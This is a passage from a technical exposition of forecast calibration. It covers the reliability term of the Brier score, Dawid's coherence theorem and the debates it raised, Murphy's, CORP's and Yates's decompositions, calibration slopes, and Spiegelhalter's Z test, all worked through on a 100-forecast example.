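An employer who paid experts for a low R to get reliable forecasts would encourage diffidence. An expert who believes the probability is q and states p expects an R of (2p − 1)(p − q), which is lowest when p is halfway between q and one half. An expert who believes 0.9 would do best to say 0.7, which has an expected R of −0.08, whereas the honest answer has an expected R of zero. R is therefore not a proper score, even though the Brier score it comes from is.

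Paying experts for a mean close to zero is no better. An expert can guarantee a mean of exactly zero by always giving a probability of 0.5. An expert who called something certain and was wrong gets an R of 1, but can bring the mean back to zero by giving a probability of 0.75 to eight things that are sure to happen.

Calibration tests in general do not ensure that a forecaster reveals everything he or she knows. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) considers an informed forecaster who wants to influence an audience and must pass a calibration test to stay credible. In the long run the forecaster can pass by, for example, stating the average chance of rain every day.

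A strict test over a short period can also fail an honest forecaster. After one day the observed frequency is either 0 or 1, so no forecast between 0.1 and 0.9 comes within 0.1 of it. The model therefore uses a margin of error that narrows over time, but slowly enough that honest forecasters rarely fail. An employer can avoid these problems by paying for a low Brier score and using R only to diagnose what went wrong.

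### What a coherent expert expects

Experts can find from their records that mean R was positive, but they cannot consistently expect it to be positive for the forecasts they are making now. Subjectivists call an expert coherent if no combination of bets at the expert's own odds would be certain to lose money, which requires the probabilities to obey the laws of probability. If a coherent expert gives an event a probability of p, then under the expert's own probabilities the outcome e has an expected value of p, and R has an expected value of zero. For example, an expert who says 0.9 but expects only 80% of such events to happen does not really believe 0.9.

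Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved a stronger result for forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next forecast, as weather forecasters do. The result applies to any set of days chosen using only information available before each day's outcome, such as the days with a forecast near 30% or the days after rain. A coherent forecaster must be certain that, if the set grows without limit, the gap between the average forecast and the fraction of events that happen will shrink to zero.

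The proof uses the forecaster's surprises, e − p. Given everything the forecaster knew at the time, each surprise has an expected value of zero and a variance of at most ¼. Dawid divides the first selected surprise by 1, the second by 2, the third by 3 and so on, then adds the results. The variance of this sum is at most ¼(1 + ¼ + 1/9 + …) = π²/24. The sum therefore converges to a finite value with probability 1, so the ordinary average of the surprises tends to zero. The same argument applies to mean R, because the forecaster fixes the weight 2p − 1 before learning the outcome.

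Dawid drew a disturbing consequence from this. Suppose a forecaster states a median for Denver's maximum temperature each day, a value the temperature is equally likely to fall above or below. For a coherent forecaster, whether each day's maximum exceeds its median is like the toss of a fair coin, independent of earlier days. If 80 of the first 100 days are warmer than their medians, the chance of so many warmer days was less than one in a billion under the forecaster's own probabilities. Yet under those same probabilities, the chance that the next day will be warmer than its median is still exactly one half.

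Correcting forecasts to match their past record is incoherent. Suppose it rained on only 20% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A forecaster who already knew this record when arriving at 30% for the next day cannot coherently change it to 20%, because that would mean holding two different probabilities on the same information. Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, report a mathematical result that also casts doubt on using calibration curves to correct probabilities.

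Feedback is essential to this argument. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews theorems showing that, without feedback, a coherent expert expects to be well calibrated on a set of similar events only if he or she regards them as independent. Suppose an expert says 0.9 about a long list of facts and thinks it equally likely that 80% or 100% of them are true. The expected value of mean R is still zero, but the expert is sure that the actual value will be about 0.08 or −0.08. Such an expert can coherently fear over-confidence, as long as he or she thinks diffidence equally likely. The paediatric cardiologists had no feedback, because they gave all their probabilities before anyone had collected the 200 cases.

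Every coherent forecaster with feedback expects to be calibrated, so that expectation is no reason to trust one of them over another. The statistician Joseph Kadane made a related point in a comment printed with Dawid's paper. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent, but if it rains on 30% of both kinds of day, their mean R will be 0.5. *On Individual Risk* (2014) calls calibration a minimal "sanity check", meaning that forecasters who fail it are doing something wrong, but those who pass it may still be making other mistakes.

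### Is such certainty reasonable?

Dawid was uneasy about the theorem because it conflicts with Cromwell's rule, a principle he found compelling. Under this rule, named by the statistician Dennis Lindley, nobody should give a probability of zero to something that could happen. A coherent forecaster gives zero probability to being poorly calibrated in the long run, even though poor calibration plainly can happen. Dawid wrote that this had shaken his confidence in coherence as a universal standard.

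Kadane thought the certainty less unreasonable, because he took it to mean believing that, in the infinitely distant future, one will have learned everything that can be learned about tomorrow's rain. He added that no finite run of forecasts can contradict a statement about an infinite one, and that nobody could really work out in advance how they would respond to every possible discovery.

Dawid had wondered whether a coherent forecaster could avoid the problem by learning from their own calibration record, but doubted it. Oakes (1985) proved that no such self-calibrating forecaster exists. If, for example, it snows whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and stays dry otherwise, R is positive every day unless the forecaster says exactly 0.5. Saying 0.5 every day keeps R at zero, although it never snows.

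The philosopher Gordon Belot used this to argue against the Bayesian account of rationality, which requires people to hold coherent probabilities and update them on evidence. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (Belot, 2013) considers all possible infinite sequences of snowy and dry days. For any forecasting method, the sequences on which it is calibrated form a "meagre" set, meaning that they are negligible in a topological sense.

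The proof imagines two players who take turns to extend a sequence by as many days as they like. Whatever the first player does, the second can add enough days whose outcomes go against the forecasts to push the average error above a quarter, either on the days with forecasts below 0.5 or on the rest. By doing this on every turn, the second player permanently ruins the forecaster's calibration. Bayesians must therefore be certain of success at a task even when they know that failure is typical. In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), Belot argues that such results make a kind of arrogance compulsory.

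Whether this matters depends on what "typical" should mean. A set can be topologically negligible and still have probability 1, so both theorems can be true. Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, call Belot's topological standard self-defeating because it itself requires extreme opinions about long-run frequencies. In a topologically typical sequence, the running fraction of snowy days keeps swinging between values near 0 and values near 1, which few people would expect of the weather. They propose testing modesty instead by whether people with rival opinions let new facts settle their disputes.

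Belot accepts that the problem need not trouble a practical statistician, and Dawid himself gave practical advice. Hospitals use a diagnostic program only while it seems to work, and change or discard it when its predictions clash with patients' outcomes. Dawid thought forecasters should treat their opinions just as tentatively, even though revising them this way is incoherent. He admitted that the revised forecasts are not guaranteed to be better calibrated.

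## How the reliability term differs from other measures of calibration and confidence

A meteorologist would report a reliability of 0.008 for the record of 100 forecasts in the earlier examples, although its mean R is 0.064. Both figures are correct because "reliability" refers to two different quantities. For the same record, a psychologist would report over-confidence of 0.08, and a medical statistician a calibration slope of 0.75 or 0.63, depending on the type of regression.

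In that record, 32 of the 40 events given a probability of 0.9 happened, as did 12 of the 20 given 0.6 and 8 of the 40 given 0.1. The mean Brier score is 0.184 and the mean D is 0.120.

### Murphy's three terms

Murphy's split begins by grouping the forecasts that share a stated probability. If the expert said p for every event in a group and a fraction f of them happened, the group's average Brier score is

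(p − f)² + f(1 − f).

The first part arises because the expert's probability for the group differs from f. The second part would remain even if the expert had said f. Murphy's reliability, REL, is the average of the first part over all 100 forecasts, which is 0.4 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.1² = 0.008.

Murphy then split the second part, using the base rate ē, the fraction of all the events that happened. The variance of the outcomes, ē(1 − ē), is the uncertainty term, UNC. It equals the average of f(1 − f) plus the spread of the group frequencies around the base rate. That spread, the average of (f − ē)², is the resolution, RES. Putting the pieces together gives

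mean B = REL − RES + UNC.

With a base rate of 0.52, UNC is 0.2496. The groups had frequencies of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, so RES is 0.0736. The sum is 0.008 − 0.0736 + 0.2496 = 0.184, as it should be.

Subtracting mean D from both sides shows how the two kinds of reliability are related:

mean R = REL + (UNC − RES) − mean D.

For the 100 forecasts, mean R is 0.008 + 0.176 − 0.120 = 0.064. The 0.176 is the penalty implied by the observed frequencies, so 0.176 − 0.120 = 0.056 of mean R is uncertainty that the expert failed to declare, and only 0.008 is Murphy's reliability (REL). Confusing the two measures would badly mislead a reader, since REL is 4% of this expert's Brier score and mean R is 35%.

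REL is normally small. Yates reports that Sanders, summarizing years of research on weather forecasts in 1973, found that poor reliability typically contributed much less to the Brier score than imperfect discrimination did.

### What better labels would save

Siegert (2017), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, derives the same three terms by scoring three sets of forecasts against the same outcomes. The expert's own forecasts score 0.184, the observed frequencies of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 score 0.176 when used as forecasts, and forecasting the base rate of 0.52 every time scores 0.2496. REL is the first score minus the second, RES is the third minus the second, and UNC is the third.

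REL is therefore the amount by which the expert's score would have improved if they had given the same groups the right probabilities. Mean R is the amount by which the score was worse than expected if the expert's own probabilities were right, which can be much larger. If events forecast at 0.9 happen 80% of the time, the average score is only 0.01 worse than it would have been with a forecast of 0.8, but 0.08 worse than expected if 0.9 were right.

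Mean R does put a lower limit on REL. As the forecasts move towards or away from one half in proportion, the average Brier score follows a parabola. Mean R gives its slope at the expert's actual forecasts, and its curvature depends on the average of (p − ½)², which equals ¼ − mean D. The lowest point of the parabola lies below the actual score by

(mean R)² / (1 − 4 × mean D).

For the 100 forecasts this is 0.0041/0.52, or 0.0079. The adjustment that achieves it turns 0.9 into about 0.80 and 0.1 into about 0.20. Choosing a separate number for each group does at least as well, so REL is at least 0.0079. Its actual value is 0.008, so nearly all of this expert's miscalibration is of the kind that mean R detects.

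In other records, REL is above zero because the expert's probabilities differ from the observed frequencies, but mean R is still zero. An expert who says 0.5 about events that always happen has a REL of 0.25. The expert who said 0.7 and 0.3 when the frequencies were 0.6 and 0.2 has a REL of 0.01, and the one who said 0.9 and 0.6 when the frequencies were 0.8 and 1 has a REL of 0.085.

REL squares the gap between each stated probability and the observed frequency, so it doesn't show whether an expert is over-confident or diffident. Suppose two experts each sort events into the same two equal groups, with observed frequencies of 0.8 and 0.2. The first expert gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the second gives 0.7 and 0.3. Both have a REL of 0.01, but their mean R is 0.08 and −0.04 respectively. An employer would need the sign of mean R to tell them how to improve.

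### Choosing the groups

Grouping is easy when an expert uses only a few round numbers. If the 100 forecasts had all differed from one another in the fourth decimal place, each would have formed its own group, with a frequency of 0 or 1. REL would then have equalled the whole Brier score, about 0.184, while mean R would hardly have changed.

Analysts avoid this by sorting forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, but the result depends on the bins. The *brier* command in Stata, a statistics program, uses ten groups unless the user chooses another number. In *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes*, Foulley (2021) tested a statistical model that had produced 377 different sets of probabilities for 384 Champions League matches. The REL for home wins was 0.0035 with equal-width bins, 0.0030 with bins holding equal numbers of matches, and 0.0116 with a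 method that fits the groups to the data. For draws, the values ranged from 0.0010 to 0.0099, an approximately tenfold difference for the same forecasts.

Binning also means that Murphy's three terms no longer add up to the Brier score, because REL compares each bin's frequency with its average forecast and ignores differences between forecasts within the bin. Stephenson and colleagues added the two missing terms, which depend on how forecasts vary within a bin and whether outcomes vary with them. They suggested counting both as part of resolution. Siegert's method of comparing scores counts them as part of reliability instead, so analysts who use the same bins can still report different reliability values.

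Mean R needs no bins, but a single average cannot show which probabilities were at fault.

### Fitting a rising curve

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan proposed a method called CORP, which chooses the groups automatically, in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020), published the next year as *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*. CORP assumes that events given higher probabilities should not happen less often than events given lower ones. It calculates how often events happened at each stated probability, from the lowest up. Wherever this frequency falls, it merges the neighbouring values and uses their joint frequency, repeating this until the frequency never falls. For example, if 2 of 10 events happened at 0.3 and only 1 of 10 at 0.4, CORP would give both groups a frequency of 3 in 20, or 0.15.

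The miscalibration term is the Brier score of the original forecasts minus that of the fitted frequencies. The discrimination term compares the fitted frequencies with the base rate, and is closer to Murphy's resolution than to D. Neither term can be negative, and together with UNC they give the Brier score exactly. If the observed frequencies rise with the forecasts, as they do for the 100 forecasts, CORP gives the same values as Murphy's decomposition, 0.008 for miscalibration and 0.0736 for discrimination.

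The test case was 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, in the summer of 2016. For one set of forecasts, changing from nine bins to ten or eleven drastically altered the calibration curve. CORP removes the need to choose the number of bins. A leading European weather model scored 0.266, worse than the 0.244 it would have scored by always forecasting the overall frequency of rain. Its miscalibration was 0.066, so replacing its probabilities with the frequencies fitted by CORP would have improved its score to 0.200. The model distinguished wetter days from drier ones, so the fault was in the probabilities it assigned to them.

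Unlike the 0.066, the curve shows the direction of the error. Rain followed only 12.5% of the model's forecasts between 0.17 and 0.38, and 48% of those between 0.40 and 0.81. Most of these forecasts were too high. On mean R, the lower group would count as diffident and nearly all of the upper group as over-confident, and the two would partly cancel. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers: The Triptych*, read curves the same way when comparing four forecasts of solar flares. Two of the curves ran below the diagonal, a sign of over-prediction.

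CORP's assumption matters when an expert gives lower probabilities to events that happen more often. For Yates's market analyst B, stocks always rose after a forecast of 20% and never after one of 70%. Murphy's formula gives these forecasts a REL of 0.565 and a RES of 0.25, the highest possible. CORP cannot fit a falling curve, so it merges the two groups at a frequency of 0.5, which gives a miscalibration of 0.315 and no discrimination. Mean R, at 0.38, also shows that something is badly wrong, but neither it nor CORP shows that the forecasts separate the two outcomes perfectly but in reverse order.

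### Variances and a covariance

Yates avoided groups altogether by treating the Brier score as an ordinary mean squared difference between two variables. Let V be the variance of the forecasts, C the covariance of forecasts and outcomes, and p̄ the average forecast. Then

mean B = ē(1 − ē) + V + (p̄ − ē)² − 2C.

The covariance is large when the expert gives higher probabilities to the events that happen, and Yates regarded it as the heart of forecasting skill. The squared gap between the average forecast and the base rate measures over-prediction or under-prediction, and forecasters call it calibration-in-the-large. For the 100 forecasts, the variance of the forecasts (V) is 0.1296, the covariance (C) is 0.0976, and the average forecast equals the base rate. The score is therefore 0.2496 + 0.1296 + 0 − 0.1952 = 0.184.

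Mean R follows in two steps. D is p − p² for each forecast, so its average is p̄(1 − p̄) − V. Subtracting this from the Brier score and collecting terms leaves

mean R = 2(V − C) + (2p̄ − 1)(p̄ − ē).

This is the formula used earlier to separate over-extremity from over-prediction, since C equals V times b, the slope of the line for predicting outcomes from forecasts. The forecasts add to mean R when their variance exceeds their covariance with the outcomes. For the 100 forecasts, mean R is 2 × (0.1296 − 0.0976) = 0.064.

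Yates printed these quantities for three of the 38 volunteers who gave probabilities for 20 basketball games, so we can calculate their mean R.

| Volunteer's rank | Brier score | Average forecast minus base rate | V | C | Mean R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.176 | −0.160 | 0.051 | 0.064 | −0.023 |
| Near the middle | 0.243 | −0.150 | 0.005 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| Worst | 0.369 | −0.118 | 0.093 | −0.017 | 0.213 |

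Twenty games are too few to judge any one volunteer, but they show how the measures differ. All three volunteers underrated the home teams by 12 to 16 percentage points. This has little effect on mean R because their average forecasts were close to one half, where the weight 2p̄ − 1 is close to zero. The middle volunteer has almost perfect reliability by mean R despite underrating home teams by 15 points. The worst volunteer gave slightly higher probabilities to home teams that lost than to those that won, and varied the forecasts widely, which is why that volunteer's mean R is so high.

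Calibration-in-the-large would reveal the shared fault, but its values can look misleadingly small because they are squared, as Merkle and Hartman (2018) point out in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*. An average forecast of 0.5 for something that happens 40% of the time gives only 0.01 on the halved scale. Squaring also removes the sign, so the plain difference between the average forecast and the observed frequency is more informative.

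Yates also divided V into two parts. One is the variation needed for forecasts to be higher, on average, when events happen than when they don't. The rest is excess variance. The basketball volunteers' forecasts varied ten or eleven times as much as necessary, on average. Well-calibrated experts have excess variance too, so it doesn't by itself show over-confidence. The 100 forecasts have an excess variance of 0.091. If the expert had said 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, with perfect reliability, it would still have been 0.052. Excess variance is zero only if forecasts don't vary among the events that happen or among those that don't.

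The covariance formula also exposes a link between Murphy's terms. Rearranged, it gives

REL = V + (p̄ − ē)² − 2C + RES,

so REL and RES are not separate skills that an analyst can measure independently. Merkle and Hartman add that if two forecasters have the same Brier score on the same questions, neither can beat the other on both terms. D and R involve a similar trade-off: with equal Brier scores, the expert who claims more certainty must have the higher mean R.

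### The calibration slope

The slope b is also a common measure of calibration. For the 100 forecasts, it is 0.0976/0.1296, or 0.75. When the expert's forecast rises by ten percentage points, the frequency of the event rises by about seven and a half. Because the average forecast matches the base rate, all of this expert's positive mean R comes from the slope being below 1.

This line predicts outcomes from forecasts. Yates drew the reverse line, which predicts forecasts from outcomes. Its slope is the average forecast for events that happened minus the average for those that didn't, which is 0.39 for the 100 forecasts. The slope would be 1 only for someone who foresaw everything with certainty, so a value below 1 is not evidence of over-confidence.

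Meteorologists use the same kind of line for quantities such as wind speed. *Common Verification Methods*, a guide to checking marine forecasts, compares the fitted line with the diagonal and notes that the fitted line becomes flatter as forecasts get worse. For probabilities, a flat line shows that the forecasts vary more than the forecaster's knowledge justifies. A forecaster who knows little can still have a slope of 1 by keeping every forecast close to the base rate.

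A straight line can predict frequencies below 0 or above 1, so many statisticians fit the slope on log-odds instead. The log-odds of p is log(p/(1 − p)), and the model, which Foulley traces to Cox in 1958, is

log-odds of the event = α + β × log-odds of the forecast.

Perfect reliability means that the intercept α is 0 and the slope β is 1. A β below 1 indicates forecasts that are too extreme. When β is 1, a negative α indicates forecasts that are too high. The 100 forecasts give a β of about 0.63, which is lower than the straight-line slope because the log-odds scale stretches distances near 0 and 1.

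The slope and the average forecast together can reveal faults that cancel out in mean R. The expert who said 0.9 and 0.6 when the frequencies were 0.8 and 1 had a mean R of zero. The straight-line slope was −0.67, because the events given the lower probability happened more often, and this added 0.075 to mean R. The average forecast of 0.75 was below the base rate of 0.9, and this subtracted 0.075.

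A slope does not detect a constant bias, so it is 1 for an expert who overstates every probability by ten points. It is undefined for an expert who always gives the same probability, although mean R can still be calculated. A slope also does not show how much miscalibration worsens the score. A slope of 0.75 worsens it only slightly if the forecasts all lie between 0.48 and 0.52, but much more if they run from 0.1 to 0.9.

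Foulley's football forecasts show that a log-odds fit and a test based on R can disagree on real data. On average, the model overestimated the probability of a home win by five or six percentage points and underestimated that of a draw by about four. The log-odds fit detected the excess for home wins, with an intercept of −0.26 (p = 0.03). The test based on R did not (p = 0.31), because the average forecast for a home win was close to one half. For draws, the log-odds fit found no clear fault, but the test based on R did (p = 0.045), because the average forecast was only 0.21. The slope for draws was close to 1, and the model had simply underestimated how often teams draw, although the positive mean R would usually be read as over-confidence.

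### Confidence minus the proportion correct

Psychologists in the tradition of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff usually ask people to choose between two answers and state their confidence in the choice, from 0.5 for a guess to 1 for certainty. They then subtract the proportion of correct answers from the mean confidence, as *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy for the calibration and the coherence of subjective probability judgments* explains. A positive difference indicates over-confidence and a negative one under-confidence.

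We can apply this to yes/no forecasts by treating a forecast of 0.1 as 90% confidence that the event won't happen. The expert with 100 forecasts was 90% confident 80 times and 60% confident 20 times, which gives a mean confidence of 0.84. The favoured outcome happened 32 + 12 + 32 = 76 times. The over-confidence is therefore 0.84 − 0.76 = 0.08.

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, used what looks like a different measure to judge intelligence analysts. Their signed confidence index sorts the forecasts into categories and adds up the gaps between forecast and frequency, reversing the sign below one half:

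index = (1/N) [Σ nₖ(fₖ − pₖ) for pₖ below ½ + Σ nₖ(pₖ − fₖ) for pₖ above ½].

Here nₖ is the number of forecasts in category k, and N is the total. Forecasts of exactly 0.5 add nothing to the sum. For the 100 forecasts the index is (40 × 0.1 + 40 × 0.1)/100 = 0.08, the same as before. The two results always match because a forecast above one half has confidence p and is correct with frequency f, while a forecast below one half has confidence 1 − p and is correct with frequency 1 − f, so the gaps are identical. At 0.5, counting half the guesses as correct makes the gap zero. The index also gives the same answer if each forecast is its own category, so it needs no bins.

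R uses the same gap but multiplies it by a weight:

R = |2p − 1| × (confidence − 1 if correct, or confidence − 0 if wrong).

All the over-confidence in the 100 forecasts is at 0.9 and 0.1, where the weight is 0.8, so mean R is 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064. The index gives every forecast except 0.5 a weight of 1.

The index and mean R can disagree about whether an expert is over-confident, because they weight errors differently. For example, an expert might give a probability of 0.9 to one group of events and 0.6 to another group of the same size, and 80% of the first group and 75% of the second might happen. The expert is over-confident by 10 points at 0.9 and diffident by 15 points at 0.6. The index is −0.025, which indicates diffidence on balance. Mean R is +0.025, which indicates over-confidence, because it counts the error at 0.9 four times as heavily as the one at 0.6. Both results are correct,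 since the index measures whether the favoured outcomes happened as often as the expert expected, while mean R measures whether less extreme forecasts would have lowered the Brier score.

Both measures come from the same subtraction, applied to different penalties. Suppose the penalty is 1 when the expert favours the wrong outcome and 0 when the expert favours the right one. The expert's confidence levels imply an error rate of 0.16, and the actual rate was 0.24, so the difference is again 0.08. The error rate, or misclassification rate, is a proper score, as Dimitriadis and colleagues note, but not a strictly proper one, because it depends only on which side of one half a forecast lies.

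The index jumps at one half. If an event is sure to happen, a forecast of 0.51 contributes −0.49, which indicates strong diffidence. Lowering the forecast to 0.49 changes the contribution to +0.51, which indicates strong over-confidence, while R changes only from −0.0098 to +0.0102. Mean R is therefore steadier when many forecasts lie near one half, but the index measures diffidence more fully when forecasts are moderately cautious, at 0.6 or 0.7.

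### Which outcome counts as the event

Restating each forecast as confidence in the favoured outcome leaves the Brier score, D and R unchanged, but it changes many of the other measures. The favoured outcome happens in 76 of the 100 forecasts, so the base rate becomes 0.76 and UNC falls from 0.2496 to 0.1824. RES falls from 0.0736 to 0.0064, although the expert knows as much as before. The straight-line slope falls from 0.75 to 0.67.

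Describing the judgements in terms of confidence also changes the explanation of the mean R. With the events as first described, all 0.064 came from a slope below 1, which looks like over-extremity. In terms of confidence, only 0.010 comes from the slope, and the other 0.054 comes from average confidence exceeding the proportion correct, which means the experts over-predicted their own success.

REL stays at 0.008 here because the forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 were wrong by the same amount in opposite directions. For the expert who said 0.7 and 0.3 when the frequencies were 0.6 and 0.2, REL falls from 0.01 to zero when it is calculated from confidence and the proportion of correct answers. That expert was 70% confident throughout, and was right 60% of the time in one group and 80% in the other, or 70% overall.

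In daily rain forecasts, rain is the obvious choice of event, and its base rate is meaningful. In a tournament that mixes elections, wars and share prices, the choice of which answer counts as the event can be arbitrary. Merkle and Hartman modified both Murphy's and Yates's decompositions because of this problem.

Even a meaningful base rate may be a poor standard of comparison. Siegert examined forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, using a score for continuous quantities. The forecasts had a resolution of 0.079 degrees when compared with the overall distribution of past temperatures, but only 0.043 degrees when compared with a simple prediction from the previous summer. The second figure was lower because temperatures had been rising, so the previous summer's temperature already helped to predict the next. The forecasts and their reliability were the same in both comparisons.

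### Information left unused

None of these measures can tell whether an expert ignored useful evidence. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, separate that failing from miscalibration by introducing a further probability. Besides the forecast p and the frequency f that follows it, let q be the probability of the event given everything the forecaster could have taken into account. The long-run Brier score is then

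average (p − f)² + average (f − q)² + average q(1 − q).

The first term is Murphy's reliability. The second is the information lost when a forecaster gives the same forecast to cases that they could have distinguished using the evidence, and the third is the uncertainty that the available evidence cannot remove.

In their example, two kinds of case are equally common, and the event has a probability of 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other. A forecaster who always says 0.5 is perfectly calibrated and also has a mean R of zero. The Brier score of 0.25 consists of 0.16 for lost information and 0.09 for unavoidable uncertainty. Because D is also 0.25, the whole penalty appears as uncertainty, although a better-informed forecaster could have removed nearly two thirds of it.

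The same could be true of the 100 forecasts. A colleague with more evidence might have been able to divide the 40 events given 0.9 into two halves, with true probabilities of 0.95 and 0.65, and the 40 given 0.1 into halves with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.35. The halves average 0.8 and 0.2, the observed frequencies. If the 20 events given 0.6 could not be divided further, the score of 0.184 would consist of 0.008 for wrong labels, 0.018 for lost information and 0.158 for the remaining uncertainty. Correcting the labels would reduce the score by less than half as much as using the extra evidence. Mean R would be 0.064 whether or not the colleague's evidence existed.

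Lost information is hard to measure in practice because q is unknown outside a simulation. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest estimating q with a powerful model that sees all the evidence, but the estimate of lost information is then only as good as the model. For a panel of experts working from memory, it may not even be clear what evidence they could have used.

The table below lists each measure and its value for the 100 forecasts. A measure needs a base rate if its calculation uses the overall frequency of the event.

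| Measure | Value | Signed? | Needs bins? | Needs a base rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean R | 0.064 | Yes | No | No |
| Murphy's reliability (REL) | 0.008 | No | Yes, unless forecasts repeat | No |
| Murphy's resolution (RES) | 0.0736 | No | Yes, unless forecasts repeat | Yes |
| CORP miscalibration | 0.008 | No | No, groups are automatic | No |
| CORP discrimination | 0.0736 | No | No, groups are automatic | Yes |
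| Covariance of forecasts and outcomes | 0.0976 | Yes, but for skill | No | Yes |
| Excess variance of forecasts | 0.091 | No | No | Yes |
| Calibration-in-the-large | 0 | No | No | Yes |
| Calibration slope, straight line | 0.75 | Yes, relative to 1 | No | Yes |
| Calibration slope, log-odds | 0.63 | Yes, relative to 1 | No | No |
| Mean confidence minus proportion correct | 0.08 | Yes | No | No |
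| Signed confidence index | 0.08 | Yes | No | No |
| Information lost | 0.018 in the imagined case | No | Yes, or a fitted curve, plus an estimate of q | No |

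## Chance, noise and recording errors as causes of a non-zero score

The expert with 100 forecasts has a mean R of 0.064, which counts as over-confidence. But even a perfectly reliable expert would rarely get a mean of exactly zero, because the outcomes of 100 events vary by chance. Careless answers and wrongly recorded outcomes also shift the mean, even when the expert's beliefs are sound.

### How far chance can move R

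For a yes/no event, R = (2p − 1)(p − e), and once the expert has stated p, only the outcome e can vary. Under perfect reliability e is 1 with probability p, so its variance is p(1 − p). The weight 2p − 1 is a constant, and multiplying by a constant multiplies the variance by its square:

variance of R = (2p − 1)²p(1 − p).

With several possible answers, R = Σpᵢ² − p_r, and only p_r varies. It equals pᵢ with probability pᵢ, so its average is Σpᵢ² and the average of its square is Σpᵢ³. Therefore

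variance of R = Σpᵢ³ − (Σpᵢ²)².

For a forecast of 0.9, R has a variance of 0.64 × 0.09 = 0.0576, or a standard deviation of 0.24. The standard deviation is 0.098 for a forecast of 0.6 and zero for 0.5. Its maximum is 0.25, for forecasts near 0.15 and 0.85. The mean R of n independent yes/no forecasts therefore has a standard error of at most 0.25/√n, which is 0.025 for 100 forecasts. For a record of that size, a mean R above 0.05 or below −0.05 is at least two standard errors from zero, whatever probabilities the expert used.

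The variance is zero for a forecast of 0 or 1, because a perfectly reliable expert who claims certainty is never wrong. One miss on such a forecast therefore disproves perfect reliability without further testing.

### Spiegelhalter's Z

In *Probabilistic prediction in patient management and clinical trials*, Spiegelhalter (1986) argued that predicting what will happen to patients should be a fundamental task for medical statisticians, and split a scoring rule to check such predictions. The test that now carries Spiegelhalter's name divides the sum of R by its standard deviation under perfect reliability:

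Z = Σ(2pᵢ − 1)(pᵢ − eᵢ) / √[Σ(2pᵢ − 1)²pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)],

where the sums run over the forecasts. For a large number of independent forecasts, Z approximately follows the standard normal distribution, so a reliable expert gets a value beyond ±1.96 about one time in twenty. In 10,000 simulated records of 1,000 reliable forecasts each, calzone's *Spiegelhalter’s Z-test*, a guide to a piece of Python software, reports a significant result 4.9% of the time. (The guide's final formula lacks the square root.)

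Of the 100 forecasts, the 80 at 0.9 or 0.1 have a variance of 0.0576 each, and the 20 at 0.6 have a variance of 0.0096 each. The total variance is 4.8, so the standard deviation is 2.19. The sum of R is 6.4, so Z = 6.4/2.19 = 2.9. A reliable expert would get a value this far from zero only three or four times in a thousand, so chance is a poor explanation for this expert's positive mean.

A shorter record can have a larger mean R but be much weaker evidence. Suppose an expert gives ten events a probability of 0.9 and eight of them happen. Mean R is 0.08, but Z is only 0.8/0.76 = 1.05. If events the expert puts at 0.9 really happen 80% of the time, an analyst needs about 35 such forecasts for an even chance of getting a significant Z, and about 85 for a four-in-five chance.

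When all the forecasts are the same, as they are here, the weight 2p − 1 cancels out of Z apart from its sign. Z is then the ordinary test of whether a proportion differs from its expected value. The weights matter only when the record contains both bold and cautious forecasts. Forecasts of 0.5 contribute nothing to Z, so Z is undefined for an expert whose forecasts are all 0.5.

The normal distribution is a poor guide for short records because the distribution of R is so lopsided. It implies that a reliable expert would get a Z of 1.05 or more about 15% of the time, but the true chance of that result, eight or fewer successes in ten, is 26%. The error can be much larger for a single forecast. For the newborn with the heart murmur, R was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. A normal variable gets that high about three times in a million, but the cardiologists' probabilities implied that R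 would do so for one such baby in 22.

Koziol (2020), in *A Note on Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models with Copas Statistics*, tested the normal approximation on simulated records of 10 to 80 forecasts. It put the upper cut-offs too low, so a test based on it would classify reliable experts as over-confident too often. A standard correction for skewness and related features gave fairly accurate cut-offs. An analyst can also simulate outcomes from the expert's stated probabilities a few thousand times and count how often mean R is at least as large as the observed value.

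Diffidence is hard to detect in a short record. If ten events are each given a probability of 0.9 and all of them happen, Z is −1.05, the lowest value possible for those forecasts. Z reaches −2 only with 36 such forecasts, and only if every event happens.

Koziol also shows that absolute error gives the same Z. For yes/no events, |p − e| minus its expected value is (2p − 1)(p − e), which is the same R that the Brier score gives. Absolute error rewards exaggeration when used as a penalty, but using it as the basis for this test would have been harmless.

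### The logarithmic version

In their 1993 paper on the program for diagnosing blue babies, Spiegelhalter and colleagues standardised the logarithmic penalty in the same way. Write E for the expected penalty, which is the entropy of the forecast. The variance of the penalty is V = Σpᵢ(log pᵢ)² − E². Over a series of cases,

Z = Σ(penalty − E) / √ΣV.

The penalty for the first baby with asphyxia was only 0.019 above its expected value, with a variance of 0.272, so Z was about 0.04. The program had given the second baby's disease a low probability, and this case raised the running Z to 2.25. Z kept rising with more babies if the program kept the expert's original probabilities, but eventually settled near zero if it updated them after each baby.

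Other parts of the program had the opposite fault. With the expert's original probabilities, Z was about −4 for reports of grunting and −5 for carbon dioxide levels. The researchers called these probabilities "rather conservative" because the more likely outcomes happened even more often than predicted.

Standardising puts the two scores on a common scale. For the 100 forecasts, mean R is 0.064 with the Brier score and 0.18 with the logarithmic score, but Z is 2.9 with both.

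### Small samples inflate REL

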